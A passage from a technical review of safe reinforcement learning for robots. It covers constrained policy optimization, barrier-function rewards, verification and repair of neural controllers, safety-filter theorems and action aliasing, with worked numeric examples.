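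2. Measure the policy's average cost and set λ ← max{0, λ + η(J_c − d)}, where η is a small step size.

The multiplier λ rises while the policy's crash rate is over budget and falls while it is under. In the example, λ starts at zero, so training favours A. A's crash rate is 1 percentage point over budget, so λ rises by 0.01η per round. Once λ passes 526, training favours B, whose crash rate is 0.9 points under budget, and λ falls by 0.009η per round. The policy then alternates between A and B, which keeps λ near 526. The rises and falls balance when 47% of the rounds use A, the same share as in the CMDP solution.

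The algorithm has therefore solved the problem on average over many rounds. But the engineer ends up saving either A or B, depending on when training stops. A real policy changes gradually rather than jumping between two options, but λ can still overshoot. Oh and colleagues mention versions that stabilise λ with a PID controller, which also responds to how long the policy has been over budget and how fast its cost is changing. With a budget of zero, λ would never settle, because even B is always over budget.

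### Constrained policy optimization

A Lagrangian method exceeds the budget until the price has risen far enough. *Constrained policy optimization* (CPO) tries to stay within the budget at every update. It approximates the effect of a small change Δ in the policy's parameters and solves

maximise gᵀΔ subject to c + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

Here g and b are the gradients of expected reward and expected cost, and c is the current cost minus the budget. The last condition limits how much the policy's behaviour can change in one update, because g and b are accurate only near the current policy. The matrix H measures how strongly the parameters affect the choice of action.

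In a simple case, the only parameter is the robot's cruising speed. Each extra 0.1 m/s earns more reward and adds 0.4 percentage points to the crash rate, and one update may change the speed by at most 0.1 m/s. If the crash rate is 0.8% and the limit is 1%, CPO raises the speed by only 0.05 m/s, because that adds the remaining 0.2 points. If the crash rate is 1.6%, the robot would have to slow down by 0.15 m/s to meet the limit, which is more than one update allows. CPO then ignores the reward and reduces the crash rate as fast as it can, slowing the robot by the full 0.1 m/s.

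Both methods depend on a measured crash rate. If a policy crashes in 0.1% of runs, a batch of 1,000 runs contains no crashes 37% of the time, and the algorithm then treats the crash rate as zero. Expected-cost budgets therefore suit frequent, measurable problems such as excessive contact force better than rare catastrophes. Engineers can use the same formulation to fine-tune VLA models.

The designer no longer has to guess a weight. Each new constraint still requires another cost function, a budget for it, and another round of training so that the policy learns the new behaviour.

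### Barrier-based rewards

A penalty for crashes works poorly in filtered training. The filter prevents the crash, so the penalty never applies, and the policy has no reason to stop proposing dangerous actions. Yang and colleagues solve this by penalising the proposal itself. Their method, CBF-RL, uses the closed-form CBF filter from the previous section during training and adds a term to the reward:

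r_cbf = min{s, 0} + [exp(−‖uₚ − u‖²/σ²) − 1].

The first part, min{s, 0}, depends on s, the margin by which the proposed action uₚ satisfies the barrier condition. It is zero if the action is acceptable and otherwise falls below zero in proportion to the violation. The part in square brackets depends on the distance between the proposed action and the executed action u. It is zero when the filter changes nothing and approaches −1 as the correction grows, so it cannot dominate the rest of the reward. The constant σ sets what counts as a large correction.

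In the previous section's example, the filter cut the approach speed from 1.5 to 1.0 m/s, and the margin was −0.5. With σ = 0.5, as in Yang and colleagues' simulated navigation task, the two parts are −0.5 and e⁻¹ − 1 = −0.63, which add up to −1.13. Their weight of 100 makes the penalty for this step 113. The penalty for proposing 1.05 m/s would have been about 6, whereas a fixed penalty per intervention would be the same for both proposals.

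By comparison, reaching the goal adds 1 to the reward, a collision subtracts 1, and driving straight at the goal at top speed adds 20 per step. The barrier term therefore dominates whenever the policy proposes a clearly unsafe action.

When h is the distance to an obstacle, the correction always equals the size of the violation, so both parts of the penalty depend on the same number. The exponential part only makes the penalty steeper for medium-sized violations. The exponential part adds more in tasks where the correction and the size of the violation differ. In stair climbing, for example, the first part depends on the joint velocities of a humanoid's leg, while the exponential part compares foot positions.

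The method needs a barrier function, h, only for a simplified model of the robot. To teach a Unitree G1 humanoid to avoid obstacles, Yang and colleagues treat it as a disc moving across the floor, and h is the disc's distance from the nearest obstacle. For stairs, h is the horizontal distance from the swinging foot to the next riser. The method doesn't need a separate barrier for every joint, but the reward does not account for dangers outside the simplified model, such as an arm hitting a shelf.

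Yang and colleagues remove the filter after training and report that the policy still mostly avoids collisions. The reward discourages unsafe proposals but cannot rule them out.

Whether a change in the surroundings requires retraining depends on what the policy can observe. The simulated navigation policy trains with obstacles in random places, and the humanoid locates obstacles with a depth camera, so adding a pillar requires no retraining in either case. A new kind of rule, such as keeping a carried tray level, needs its own barrier function and more training.

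### Retraining on counterexamples

Random training runs may never reach the few situations in which a policy fails. Counterexample-guided retraining looks for these situations deliberately:

1. Train the policy in the usual way.
2. Search for a starting state or disturbance that leads to a violation.
3. Add what the search found to the training data, together with the correct behaviour or a penalty.
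4. Train again, and repeat until the search finds nothing.

Hamilton and colleagues call this family *adversarial training or retraining* and note that most such methods start from a policy that already performs well. Starting from an untrained policy also works but takes longer. The search can target corrupted sensor readings instead of dangerous states.

If the search in step 2 only samples runs or follows gradients, an empty result means that the policy has passed a harder test than usual, whereas an empty result from a verifier that covers every starting state is a proof.

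In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds on a cruise-control task, in which a car must not hit a car driving ahead at constant speed. They first fine-tuned five controllers for another 200,000 time steps with STLGym, which learns from sampled runs. None became completely safe in tests, and some earned much less reward than before.

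They then built two loops around verifiers and specified in advance which states make a crash unavoidable. Both loops ended with a proof of safety, the first after 25 seconds on average and the second, for conventional neural networks, after about half an hour. However, the loops changed 97% and 48% of the controllers' actions respectively, although the training data included safe behaviour from the original controller to prevent unnecessary changes. A neural network uses the same parameters in every state, so correcting its action in one state also changes its actions in many others.

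To add a constraint, engineers repeat the search for counterexamples under the new rule and continue training the existing policy. They also have to keep the earlier counterexamples in the training data, or the policy may lose the old corrections.

### Verifying the policy together with the robot

The verifier has to analyze the policy and the robot's dynamics together, for every starting state at once. A proof about the network alone would not be enough, because whether a speed of 1 m/s is safe depends on where the robot is and what actions it takes next.

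Suppose that a robot starts between 0.5 and 1.0 m from a wall and updates its speed every tenth of a second. At distance d, its policy commands a speed of 2(d − 0.2) towards the wall, or zero if d is below 0.2 m. The next distance is then

d − 0.1 × 2(d − 0.2) = 0.8d + 0.04.

The robot slows down as it approaches and never comes closer than 0.2 m. After one step, its distance is between 0.44 and 0.84 m.

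A simple verifier stores only a range for each quantity. It calculates that the speed is between 0.6 and 1.6 m/s, so the distance after one step is between 0.5 − 0.16 = 0.34 m and 1.0 − 0.06 = 0.94 m. This range is correct but too wide, because it combines the closest position with the highest speed, which the robot reaches only when it is far away. The excess grows with every step. After four steps the range includes the wall, so the verifier cannot confirm that the policy is safe.

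Modern verifiers have two remedies. They can express each bound as a linear function of the starting state, such as 0.8d + 0.04, which preserves the link between position and speed. This gives the exact answer here, but in a larger network each neuron that responds nonlinearly adds some error. Verifiers can also split the starting range. With the halves 0.5–0.75 m and 0.75–1.0 m, even the simple calculation gives 0.39–0.89 m after one step, which halves the excess. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that combines both remedies. It splits only the regions that are still undecided, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of them at once.

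The way a formula is written also affects whether interval analysis can prove a property. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) gives an example in which a quantity must not be positive. One form of the expression produces the range −5.75 to 1.5, which is too wide to prove this. An algebraically identical form, in which fewer variables appear twice, produces −5 to 0 and completes the proof.

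According to *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a controller for drug delivery, verifiers that step through time can give guarantees only for a limited period, because their errors build up. Its alternative is a barrier certificate. For a fixed policy π, the verifier checks that

ḣ(x, π(x)) ≥ −αh(x)

for every state x in the safe set. This is the CBF condition from the previous section, except that the policy's own action must satisfy it, whereas a filter needs only some available action to do so. One check over all states then covers unlimited time. Stepping through time can sometimes achieve the same, however. If all the states reachable at the next step already lie within the present set, later steps cannot add anything new. Kresse and colleagues' verifier reached this point within 200 steps for every cruise-control car that they repaired.

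If a new forbidden area appears after deployment, an engineer can check whether it overlaps the stored set of reachable states, since that set depends on the policy and the dynamics but not on which states are forbidden. If they don't overlap, the policy is safe under the new rule without any change. If they do, a finer calculation may still show that the policy can't reach the new area. Otherwise, the policy needs retraining or repair.

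### Training a policy that is easier to verify

A verifier can fail to prove that a safe policy is safe because the verifier's bounds are too loose. Counterexample-guided training does not address this problem. Li and colleagues add that this training usually needs a carefully chosen starting network and may produce a network that is hard to verify.

*Certified training* puts the verifier's bound into the training objective. Suppose that a proof requires g(x) > 0 for every state, where g might be the margin in the barrier condition. The algorithm divides the state space into boxes and calculates a guaranteed lower bound for g on each. It then minimises the average of

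max{0, −(lower bound of g on the box)}.

This loss measures how far each whole box is from a proof, whereas an ordinary loss measures errors at sampled points. If a box is hard to improve, the algorithm splits it. In a test with a simulated drone moving in two dimensions, Li and colleagues verified the resulting model five times as fast as one from counterexample-guided training.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to find a barrier certificate. The loss covers all the conditions that the certificate must meet, so a loss of exactly zero proves that the certificate meets them, without separate verification.

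*Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) argues for a counterexample loop with a verifier because certified training is often too conservative or fails to give a formal guarantee. A small but non-zero loss is indeed not a proof. But the two approaches are compatible, and Li and colleagues suggest adding counterexamples to certified training.

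A new constraint changes g, so the designer has to train and verify again. The new policy should at least be in a form the verifier can handle.

### How large a system the proofs can cover

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) compared its verifier, CLIPPER, with five others on twelve problems from a 2025 competition. In each problem, a neural controller has to reach a goal without entering forbidden states. The controller meets this requirement in eight of the problems, and CLIPPER proved this for six of them, more than any other tool. The largest of those six had six state variables, and no tool could verify a quadrotor with twelve.

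Other work reports larger numbers, but for different kinds of proof:

| System | State variables | What the proof establishes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, attitude control | 6 | The controller reaches its goal and avoids forbidden states | Akinwande and colleagues |
| Quadrotor | 10 | Trajectories within a region converge | Harapanahalli and colleagues |
| Airplane | 12 | Bounds on the reachable states; the controller fails its requirement | Akinwande and colleagues |
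| Higher-dimensional test systems | Up to 72 | Bounds on the reachable states under limited disturbances | Shen and Chou |

Harapanahalli and colleagues took under ten minutes to train the quadrotor's controller and prove convergence, meaning that the drone returns to its planned path after a disturbance as long as it stays within the region the proof covers. The proof does not show that the planned path avoids obstacles. Their check needs 2ⁿ calculations for n state variables, which is 1,024 for this drone's ten variables but about a billion for 30.

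*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) handles the largest systems. Training penalises the size of the reachable set, starting with short time spans and small disturbances and gradually increasing both. A planner then uses the resulting bounds to choose actions. The bounds cover a limited period, and they establish the robot's safety only if they stay clear of the failure set.

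The number of state variables is also only a rough guide to difficulty. Every tool that Akinwande and colleagues tried on a four-variable spacecraft-docking problem either failed or did not support the problem, but Kresse and colleagues certified all three of their own docking controllers, whose structure is easier to analyse. Still, none of the obstacle-avoidance proofs described here comes close to covering a humanoid. The twelve leg joints of Yang and colleagues' robot alone account for 24 state variables, a position and a velocity for each joint.

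### Repairing a policy without retraining it

Repair changes the policy only where verification has failed, but the faulty action may come well before the collision. In the braking example from the first section, the robot can no longer stop when it is 0.4 m from the wall, so the repair has to change what it does at 0.6 m.

Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO, finds the right place by working backwards. It applies to controllers that divide the state space into many small cells and assign one action to each. The authors use *differentiable weightless controllers*, which learn like neural networks but consist of a digital circuit. The repair proceeds as follows:

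1. Calculate the reachable states step by step until some of them lead to a violation.
2. Look for a different action that avoids it.
3. If no action does, mark these states as lost, go back one step and look for a safe sequence that is one action longer.
4. Choose one action for every affected cell so that all the repairs so far work together, staying close to the original policy.
5. Continue the verification from the earliest step that the changes affect.

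Step 4 is necessary because two repairs may require different actions in the same cell. If they do, the method goes further back to look for alternatives. It either ends with a proof or reports that it could not find one. The method produces a small additional circuit that corrects the action in the repaired cells and leaves every other action unchanged.

In the cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. Given only the rule that the cars must not touch, it took an average of 19 seconds and changed 12.6% of the controllers' actions, mostly near states in which a crash is unavoidable. When Kresse and colleagues also supplied those states, the time fell to 2 seconds and the changes to 8.2%. Repair raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861.

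The repairs in other tasks were much smaller. In the least safe of the three docking controllers, ReachECO changed 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. A simulated car had completed 1,000 test runs without a violation, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed verification. Kresse and colleagues cannot say whether the tests had missed a real danger or the verifier's bounds were too wide. They see longer sequences of actions and robots with more state variables as the main obstacles. The docking and driving problems have only four state variables each.

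One way to repair an ordinary neural network is to add a small network that is active only in the faulty region. Kresse and colleagues tried this with an existing method, REASSURE, and changed only 1.2% of the actions, although the original network was safer to begin with. Their verifier did not support the patched network, so they could not prove that the repair had worked.

### Repairing a policy when a new obstacle appears

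A robot in a mine or warehouse may work for months in the same place before someone installs a new machine. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, study how to restore a proof of safety in this situation. They start with a policy that has a barrier certificate, which is itself a neural network. They draw a box around the new obstacle, keep the old policy and certificate outside it, and try three increasingly expensive repairs inside:

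- keep the policy and adjust only the last layer of the certificate, which is a linear optimisation problem;
- adjust the policy as well;
- train a new policy and certificate for the box.

They then check that the old and new certificates fit together wherever the robot can enter or leave the box. Without this check, the robot could be in a state that the old certificate does not cover when it leaves the repaired area.

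Lv and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems. In problem B1, handling the first new obstacle took 68 seconds, and the next two took about 14 seconds each. Complete retraining took 25 minutes for the first obstacle and did not finish within two hours for the second. In a pendulum task, the first obstacle required local retraining and took more than 15 minutes to handle, but later ones took less than 90 seconds because the method could reuse the new certificate. After five obstacles, the average reward across the four problems was 16.2% lower than the original policy's.

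If the box is too small, the robot has no room to avoid the obstacle and the repair fails. The repair that needs the least computation also stops working when the box is too large. Lv and colleagues suggest starting with a box twice the size of the obstacle.

Lv and colleagues also compared repair with a runtime filter. Over 200 runs of B1 with three new obstacles, the filter used 573 seconds of computing time and intervened 1,354 times, and 97% of the runs were completed. The repairs took 96 seconds in total, and the repaired policy completed every run. If the filter's computing time is spread evenly, at about 2.9 seconds per run, repair uses less time in total after roughly 33 runs. For a short-lived obstacle, a filter is the better choice, as they acknowledge. The robot also needs a way to stay safe during the repair, such as waiting outside the affected area.

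## What mathematical results guarantee, and under which assumptions

Researchers use the word "guarantee" for at least three different statements about a robot:

| Result | What it establishes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance under a valid filter | From any state in the safe set, the robot stays in the set forever, whatever the policy proposes | A correct model of the robot, or a bound on model errors and disturbances |
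| Expected cost within a budget (CMDP) | The average safety cost over many runs is at most d | A reliable estimate of the average, and operating conditions like those in training |
| Verified policy | From any state in a chosen region, one particular policy avoids the failure set for T steps | A correct model, and bounds tight enough to complete the proof |

Invariance covers all future time and every policy, including those not yet trained. A robot that never fails also meets any cost budget, but a robot within its budget may still crash on any given run. A verification result covers every start in its region, but often only for a limited time. If the robot chooses ten actions per second and the proof covers 200 steps, the guarantee lasts 20 seconds. It extends further only if the reachable states stop spreading, as they did for the repaired cruise-control policies in the previous section.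 However, a verified policy needs no filter, while invariance holds only as long as the filter is in place. The CMDP guarantee is the weakest of the three, but engineers can check it without equations of motion by running the robot many times.

Invariance requires the bound on disturbances because Oh and colleagues count an action as safe only if every possible next state lies in the safe set. If wind gusts follow a normal distribution, a gust of any strength is possible, so for most drones no safe set exists until the designer cuts off the distribution at a maximum strength.

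### A filter as part of the robot's world

Oh and colleagues prove that a filter can make a policy safer without making it worse at its task, contrary to what many researchers have assumed. The proof assumes an ideal filter that is present in both training and operation.

They start from the problem that a designer would like to solve, which is to maximise the expected total reward among all policies that avoid the failure set with probability 1. Let Ω* be the maximal safe set. In a state x, the safe actions are those that keep the robot in Ω* whatever happens next. A *perfect filter*, their name for the least restrictive filter, is a function φ(x, u) that takes a state and a proposed action and returns the executed action. For every x in Ω*, it has two properties:

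1. φ(x, u) is a safe action for any proposal u.
2. φ(x, u) = u if u is already safe.

The definition doesn't specify which safe action replaces an unsafe one, so a perfect filter may brake fully or make a small correction. The CBF filter from the earlier example is not perfect, because it changed a safe action and so violated the second condition. It cut the robot's speed from 1.5 to 1.0 m/s at 0.5 m from the wall. The robot could stop instantly, and after a tenth of a second at 1.5 m/s it would still have been 0.35 m from the wall.

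Oh and colleagues then treat the filter as part of the robot's surroundings. In this *filtered decision process*, proposing u in state x has the effect and the reward of executing φ(x, u). The learning algorithm needs no changes and no information about the filter. It simply trains in a world where no proposal leads to a crash. The theorem makes three claims:

1. The robot never leaves Ω* during training, whichever learning algorithm proposes the actions.
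2. An algorithm that is known to converge on ordinary decision processes of this type also converges on the filtered one.
3. If a policy's expected return in the filtered process is within ε of the best possible, then the policy and filter together are within ε of the best policy that never fails.

The first claim holds, as it does for any valid filter, because the robot starts in Ω* and the filter executes only actions that keep it there. The second holds because the filtered process is an ordinary decision process, with bounded rewards and rules that do not change over time, so existing convergence proofs apply to it directly.

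This example illustrates the third claim. A robot that can stop instantly is 0.12 m from a wall, and its goal is close to the wall. For the next tenth of a second, it can propose a speed of 0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 m/s, but the last two would make it hit the wall. Suppose the three safe speeds lead to long-run rewards of 3, 6 and 7. If the filter replaces the unsafe speeds with 1.0 m/s, the five proposals lead to rewards of 3, 6, 7, 7 and 7. If it stops the robot instead, the rewards are 3, 6, 7, 3 and 3. The best reward is 7 in both cases, the same as if the robot could choose only from the safe speeds. A stricter filter that capped speed at 0.5 m/s would lower the best reward to 6.

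The general proof makes this comparison in every state at once. The best achievable value V satisfies the *Bellman equation*

V(x) = max over u of { r(x, u) + γE[V(x′)] },

where x′ is the next state. For the designer's original problem, the maximum runs over the safe actions. For the filtered process, it runs over all proposals, with φ(x, u) in place of u. The first property of a perfect filter ensures that no proposal can achieve more than a safe action would. The second ensures that every safe action remains available. The two maxima are therefore equal for any function V, so the two problems have the same Bellman equation. That equation has only one bounded solution when γ is below 1, because applying the right-hand side to two different candidates always brings them closer together. The best filtered policy and the best safe policy must then have the same value.

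Finally, a trained policy keeps its value when it moves from the imagined world to the real one, because the robot executes exactly the same actions in both. The filter is treated as part of the world in the first case and as an addition to the policy in the second.

### Where the theorem stops

Exact reachability tables become impractical for robots with more than about six state variables, so designers use either a valid but overly strict filter or a learned approximation. The strict filter keeps the theorem's safety guarantee but blocks some safe actions, while the guarantee no longer applies to the learned approximation.

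With a strict but valid filter, the first two claims still hold, but the proof of the third shows only that training can find the best policy the filter allows. That policy may be nearly as good as the best safe policy, or it may be useless. For example, if the goal is 0.2 m from a door frame and the filter requires 0.3 m of clearance, the robot cannot reach the goal however it is trained.

Even the first claim fails when the filter is learned. In Oh and colleagues' simulations, a filter that relied on a learned safety value allowed some violations during training, while one that simulated its fallback policy allowed none. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar equivalence for a perfect filter but states that the result is not a guarantee for its own controller, whose filter is a neural network. The method also updates its filter during training, which is a second reason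 Oh and colleagues' theorem does not cover it, since the theorem requires a fixed filter.

The convergence claim holds only under the assumptions of the convergence proof it relies on. Such proofs exist, for example, for Q-learning with a table of values, if the algorithm keeps trying every action in every state. They guarantee little about a large neural network after a fixed number of training runs. Oh and colleagues prove nothing about the speed of learning, so an engineer cannot use the theorem to predict whether filtered training will beat a CMDP method within a week of computing time. Zhang and colleagues add that the chosen type of policy must be able to represent an optimal one, which a small network may not be able to do.

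The theorem also assumes that the robot starts in Ω* and that the filter receives the true state. Outside Ω*, an ordinary filter has no safe action available. Zhang and colleagues train their filter to handle this case, which might arise when someone pushes a humanoid hard. The filter minimises the size of its correction plus λ times any predicted harm. If this minimisation is exact, the predicted peak harm exceeds the lowest achievable level by at most D²/λ, where D is the largest distance between two actions. With D = 2 and λ = 100, the excess is at most 0.04 in the units used for harm. The prediction comes from a learned critic, so the bound does not cover the critic's errors.

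None of this applies to a filter that engineers add to a finished policy, since that policy has had no chance to adapt. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) bounds the loss in this case:

loss of return ≤ √2 γA√δ / (1 − γ)²,

where A is the largest effect that any single action can have on the expected return, and δ measures how much the filter changes the policy's action probabilities (as a Kullback–Leibler divergence). The bound is correct but usually too loose to be useful. Suppose that the robot earns between 0 and 1 per step, with γ = 0.99, A = 1 and δ = 0.01. The return can never exceed 100, yet the bound allows a loss of 1,400. To guarantee a loss of no more than 10, δ would have to be about 0.0000005. For many filters, δ is not even finite. A filter that moves unsafe proposals to the nearest safe action executes actions exactly on the edge of the safe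 range with positive probability, whereas a policy that draws from a continuous distribution hits any exact value with probability zero.

### Action aliasing

Oh and colleagues' result concerns the best policy, but a learning algorithm still has to find it. A filter can make the search harder because it may correct several different proposed actions to the same executed action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing* and studies how it affects two ways of including the filter in training.

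Training can treat the filter as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do, or as the last layer of the policy. In the second case, the algorithm learns about executed actions and calculates how each one depends on the proposed action. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same for both. In either case the policy proposes an action, the filter corrects it and the robot moves, so the two differ only in where the boundary between policy and environment lies.

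The difference matters for algorithms in which a *critic* estimates the long-run return of each action and the policy moves its proposal in the direction that increases the estimate. Suppose the CBF filter limits the approach speed to 1.0 m/s, but the best speed is 0.8 m/s because the robot has to turn soon. The policy currently proposes 1.5 m/s.

If the filter is treated as part of the environment, the critic evaluates the actions the policy proposes. Proposed speeds of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 m/s all lead to the same motion and the same return, so an accurate critic assigns them the same value and the policy gets no training signal to slow down. Markgraf and colleagues call this a *flat-lining critic*.

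If the filter belongs to the policy, the critic rates executed actions and can tell that 0.8 m/s would be better than 1.0. The algorithm must then work out how to change the proposal, using the chain rule:

change in return per unit of proposal = (change in return per unit of executed action) × (change in executed action per unit of proposal).

The second factor is zero, because a slightly lower proposal still results in 1.0 m/s. Other researchers had already named this the *zero-gradient problem*. With two directions of motion, only part of the signal is lost. When the filter changes (1.5, 0.4) to (1.0, 0.4), the second factor becomes the matrix

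[0 0; 0 1],

so the policy can still improve its sideways speed but not its approach speed. In a corner, where a second wall also limits the sideways speed, every entry is zero and the policy learns nothing from that state.

When the filter is treated as part of the environment, an inaccurate critic can help. A learned critic is a smooth approximation that usually slopes a little even where the true return is flat, and that slope may happen to point toward better actions. When the filter is part of the policy, the zero in the chain rule is exact however inaccurate the critic is, so Markgraf and colleagues expected aliasing to do more harm in that case.

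Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two approaches produce identical updates throughout training for some algorithms that choose actions at random and learn only how good each *state* is. A2C, for example, makes a proposal more likely if it turned out better than expected, without using the slope of the critic or the filter. Aliasing can still slow learning, as when all the random proposals fall between 1.3 and 1.7 m/s and so work out equally well.

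### Remedies for aliasing

The usual remedy, as in CBF-RL, is to penalise the proposal itself, here by subtracting w‖u − φ(x, u)‖² from the reward, where w weights the squared correction. When the filter is part of the policy, a reward penalty does not remove the zero in the chain rule, so researchers instead add the squared correction directly to the quantity that the policy minimises. This *correction loss* depends only on the present step and has no effect once the proposal reaches the edge of the safe range. Markgraf and colleagues propose a *penalty critic*, a second network that predicts all future corrections and can move proposals further inside the safe range.

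They tested these remedies in four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, navigating around three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They trained each version seven times with TD3, an algorithm that follows the critic's slope, and tried four values of w. The table gives the average return in later tests for the best w in each case. Returns closer to zero are better.

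| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in policy | With correction loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, placing the filter in the policy was clearly worse in three of the four tasks, as the theory predicts, and several training runs failed to converge. Both remedies improved results in all four tasks. In statistical tests, at least one of them matched or beat the environment approach with a penalty in every task. Training took roughly 3.5 to 12.5 times as long, because the algorithm must differentiate through the filter's optimisation at every update. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of around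 20 in the navigation task. Choosing the best of four weights also biases the comparison in the remedies' favour. With A2C, the two approaches without remedies gave identical results in all four tasks, again as predicted.

In the pendulum task, raising the weight w from 0.1 to 2 lowered the average return of the environment approach from −13.2 to −45.5. In the building task, a weight of 1 eliminated the filter's interventions but lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1.

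In theory, penalizing corrections should not reduce the return of the best safe policy, because a policy that already proposes the best safe action needs no correction. In practice, the learner explores at random and its critic makes errors, so a strong penalty can keep the policy well away from the edge of the safe range, even when the best action is on that edge.

### Why an optimal policy can crash without its filter

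For the robot 0.12 m from the wall, proposals of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 m/s were all worth 7 when the filter replaced unsafe speeds with 1.0 m/s. A policy that proposes 2.0 m/s is therefore optimal in Oh and colleagues' sense, but without the filter it drives into the wall within a tenth of a second. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) states more generally that the guarantee applies to the filtered action, so the filter must remain in place.

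The result partly depends on how the filter intervenes. With the version that brakes, an unsafe proposal was worth only 3, which gave the policy an incentive to choose 1.0 m/s itself. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), policies learn in this way to avoid overrides that would interfere with their task, though they still run with the filter on. A filter that makes the smallest possible correction interferes less with the task, so the policy may remain more dependent on it.

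A correction penalty breaks the tie in any case. Since a policy can earn the full return without incurring penalties, a policy that is *exactly* optimal under the penalty never needs a correction, and removing a perfect filter would not change its behaviour. The guarantee is much weaker for a nearly optimal policy, because a small loss of return does not imply a small risk. With w = 1, a correction of 0.5 m/s incurs a penalty of 0.25. A policy whose return is only 0.1 below the best could still need such a correction in 40% of its runs, and without the filter each of those runs might end in a crash.

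The filter also keeps the robot away from dangerous states, so the policy is not trained on them. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) used SAC, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train simulated robots with a filter. Without the filter, these robots collided in 98% of test runs.

### Barrier functions in discrete time

The CBF condition limits how fast the safety margin h may fall at each instant, but a real robot holds each command for a short time Δt. Yang and colleagues calculate how much protection remains. They consider a robot whose action is its velocity, and a controller that satisfies the CBF condition in every state. Over one step, the rate limit would reduce h by at most αΔt·h if the rate stayed constant. Because h can curve, the actual change differs from this straight-line estimate. If the difference never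 exceeds μ, then

h after one step ≥ (1 − αΔt)h − μ.

Applying this k times gives their bound:

h(x_k) ≥ (1 − αΔt)^k h(x₀) − μ/(αΔt).

The first term shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative, provided that αΔt is at most 1. The second is the error term. Each step adds an error of up to μ and multiplies earlier errors by 1 − αΔt, so the total error never exceeds μ/(αΔt).

For example, suppose a robot drives at 1 m/s along the inside of a circular fence with a radius of 2 m, and h is its distance from the fence. Each command directs it parallel to the fence, so the condition holds at that instant, but the robot then travels in a straight line until the next command and drifts slightly outwards. With Δt = 0.1 s, the drift is about (1 × 0.1)²/(2 × 2) = 0.0025 m per step. If α = 2 and no larger error occurs anywhere, the robot can end up at most 0.0025/(2 × 0.1) = 0.0125 m beyond the fence.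 With Δt = 0.01 s, the limit is about 0.001 m. The error term vanishes as Δt approaches zero. Yang and colleagues trained their humanoid with steps of 0.005 s. A designer can also move the boundary inwards by the size of the error term.

The error is harmless for some shapes. The distance from a flat wall does not curve, and a robot driving in a straight line past a round pillar ends up further from it than estimated. Gadipudi and colleagues use this to prove a bound without an error term for walls, round obstacles and other robots.

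Yang and colleagues' bound justifies using a simple filter formula in a simulator. It does not show that their finished policy is safe without the filter, because it assumes a controller that already meets the CBF condition, which a learned policy may not satisfy. The bound also requires an h without kinks. In their navigation task, h is the distance to the nearest of several obstacles and walls, so it has a kink wherever two of them are tied for nearest.

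### A bound for a policy without a filter

Gadipudi and colleagues train a policy partly by *distillation*, in which the policy learns to copy the actions that the filter would choose in artificially generated states close to a collision. They then prove a result about how copying errors affect safety.

The policy's action violates the CBF condition by some amount ν. For a wall or a fixed obstacle, ν is at most the distance between the policy's action and the filter's, provided the filter's action satisfies the condition. A policy that copies the filter to within 0.1 m/s therefore approaches a wall at most 0.1 m/s too fast. If the robot controls its velocity directly and ν never exceeds ν̄, then h never falls below −ν̄/α. With α = 2 and ν̄ = 0.1 m/s, the robot goes at most 5 cm past the intended boundary, however long it runs. If the boundary includes a margin of more than 5 cm, the robot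 never collides.

This is a real guarantee for a policy on its own, but it needs a limit on ν in every state that the robot visits, while training only reduces the average error. For averages, Gadipudi and colleagues prove a weaker result. If ρ is the margin, the probability that the robot is in collision with a given obstacle at a given step is at most

C × (average of ν²) / (αρ)².

The constant C describes how well the training states cover those that occur in operation. If the robot visits some region ten times as often as training sampled it, C is at least 10. With α = 2, ρ = 0.1 m, a typical violation of 0.01 m/s and perfect coverage (C = 1), the bound is 0.25% per step. Over 100 steps, this adds up to 25%. With C = 10, the total exceeds 100%, which provides no information, though the true risk may be far lower. Gadipudi and colleagues found that their bounds held for all 75 trained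 policies they checked, but this doesn't show that the bounds are tight enough to rely on.

### Is a filtered policy just another policy?

A policy followed by a filter takes in a state and produces an action, so the combination is itself a policy. Oh and colleagues use this fact in their proof, where they treat the two as a single "executed policy". A filter therefore cannot achieve anything that the best unfiltered policy could not, and training could in principle produce the same function directly. But the existence of such a policy does not prove that the filter is unnecessary, because it does not guarantee that training will find the policy or that anyone could recognise it.

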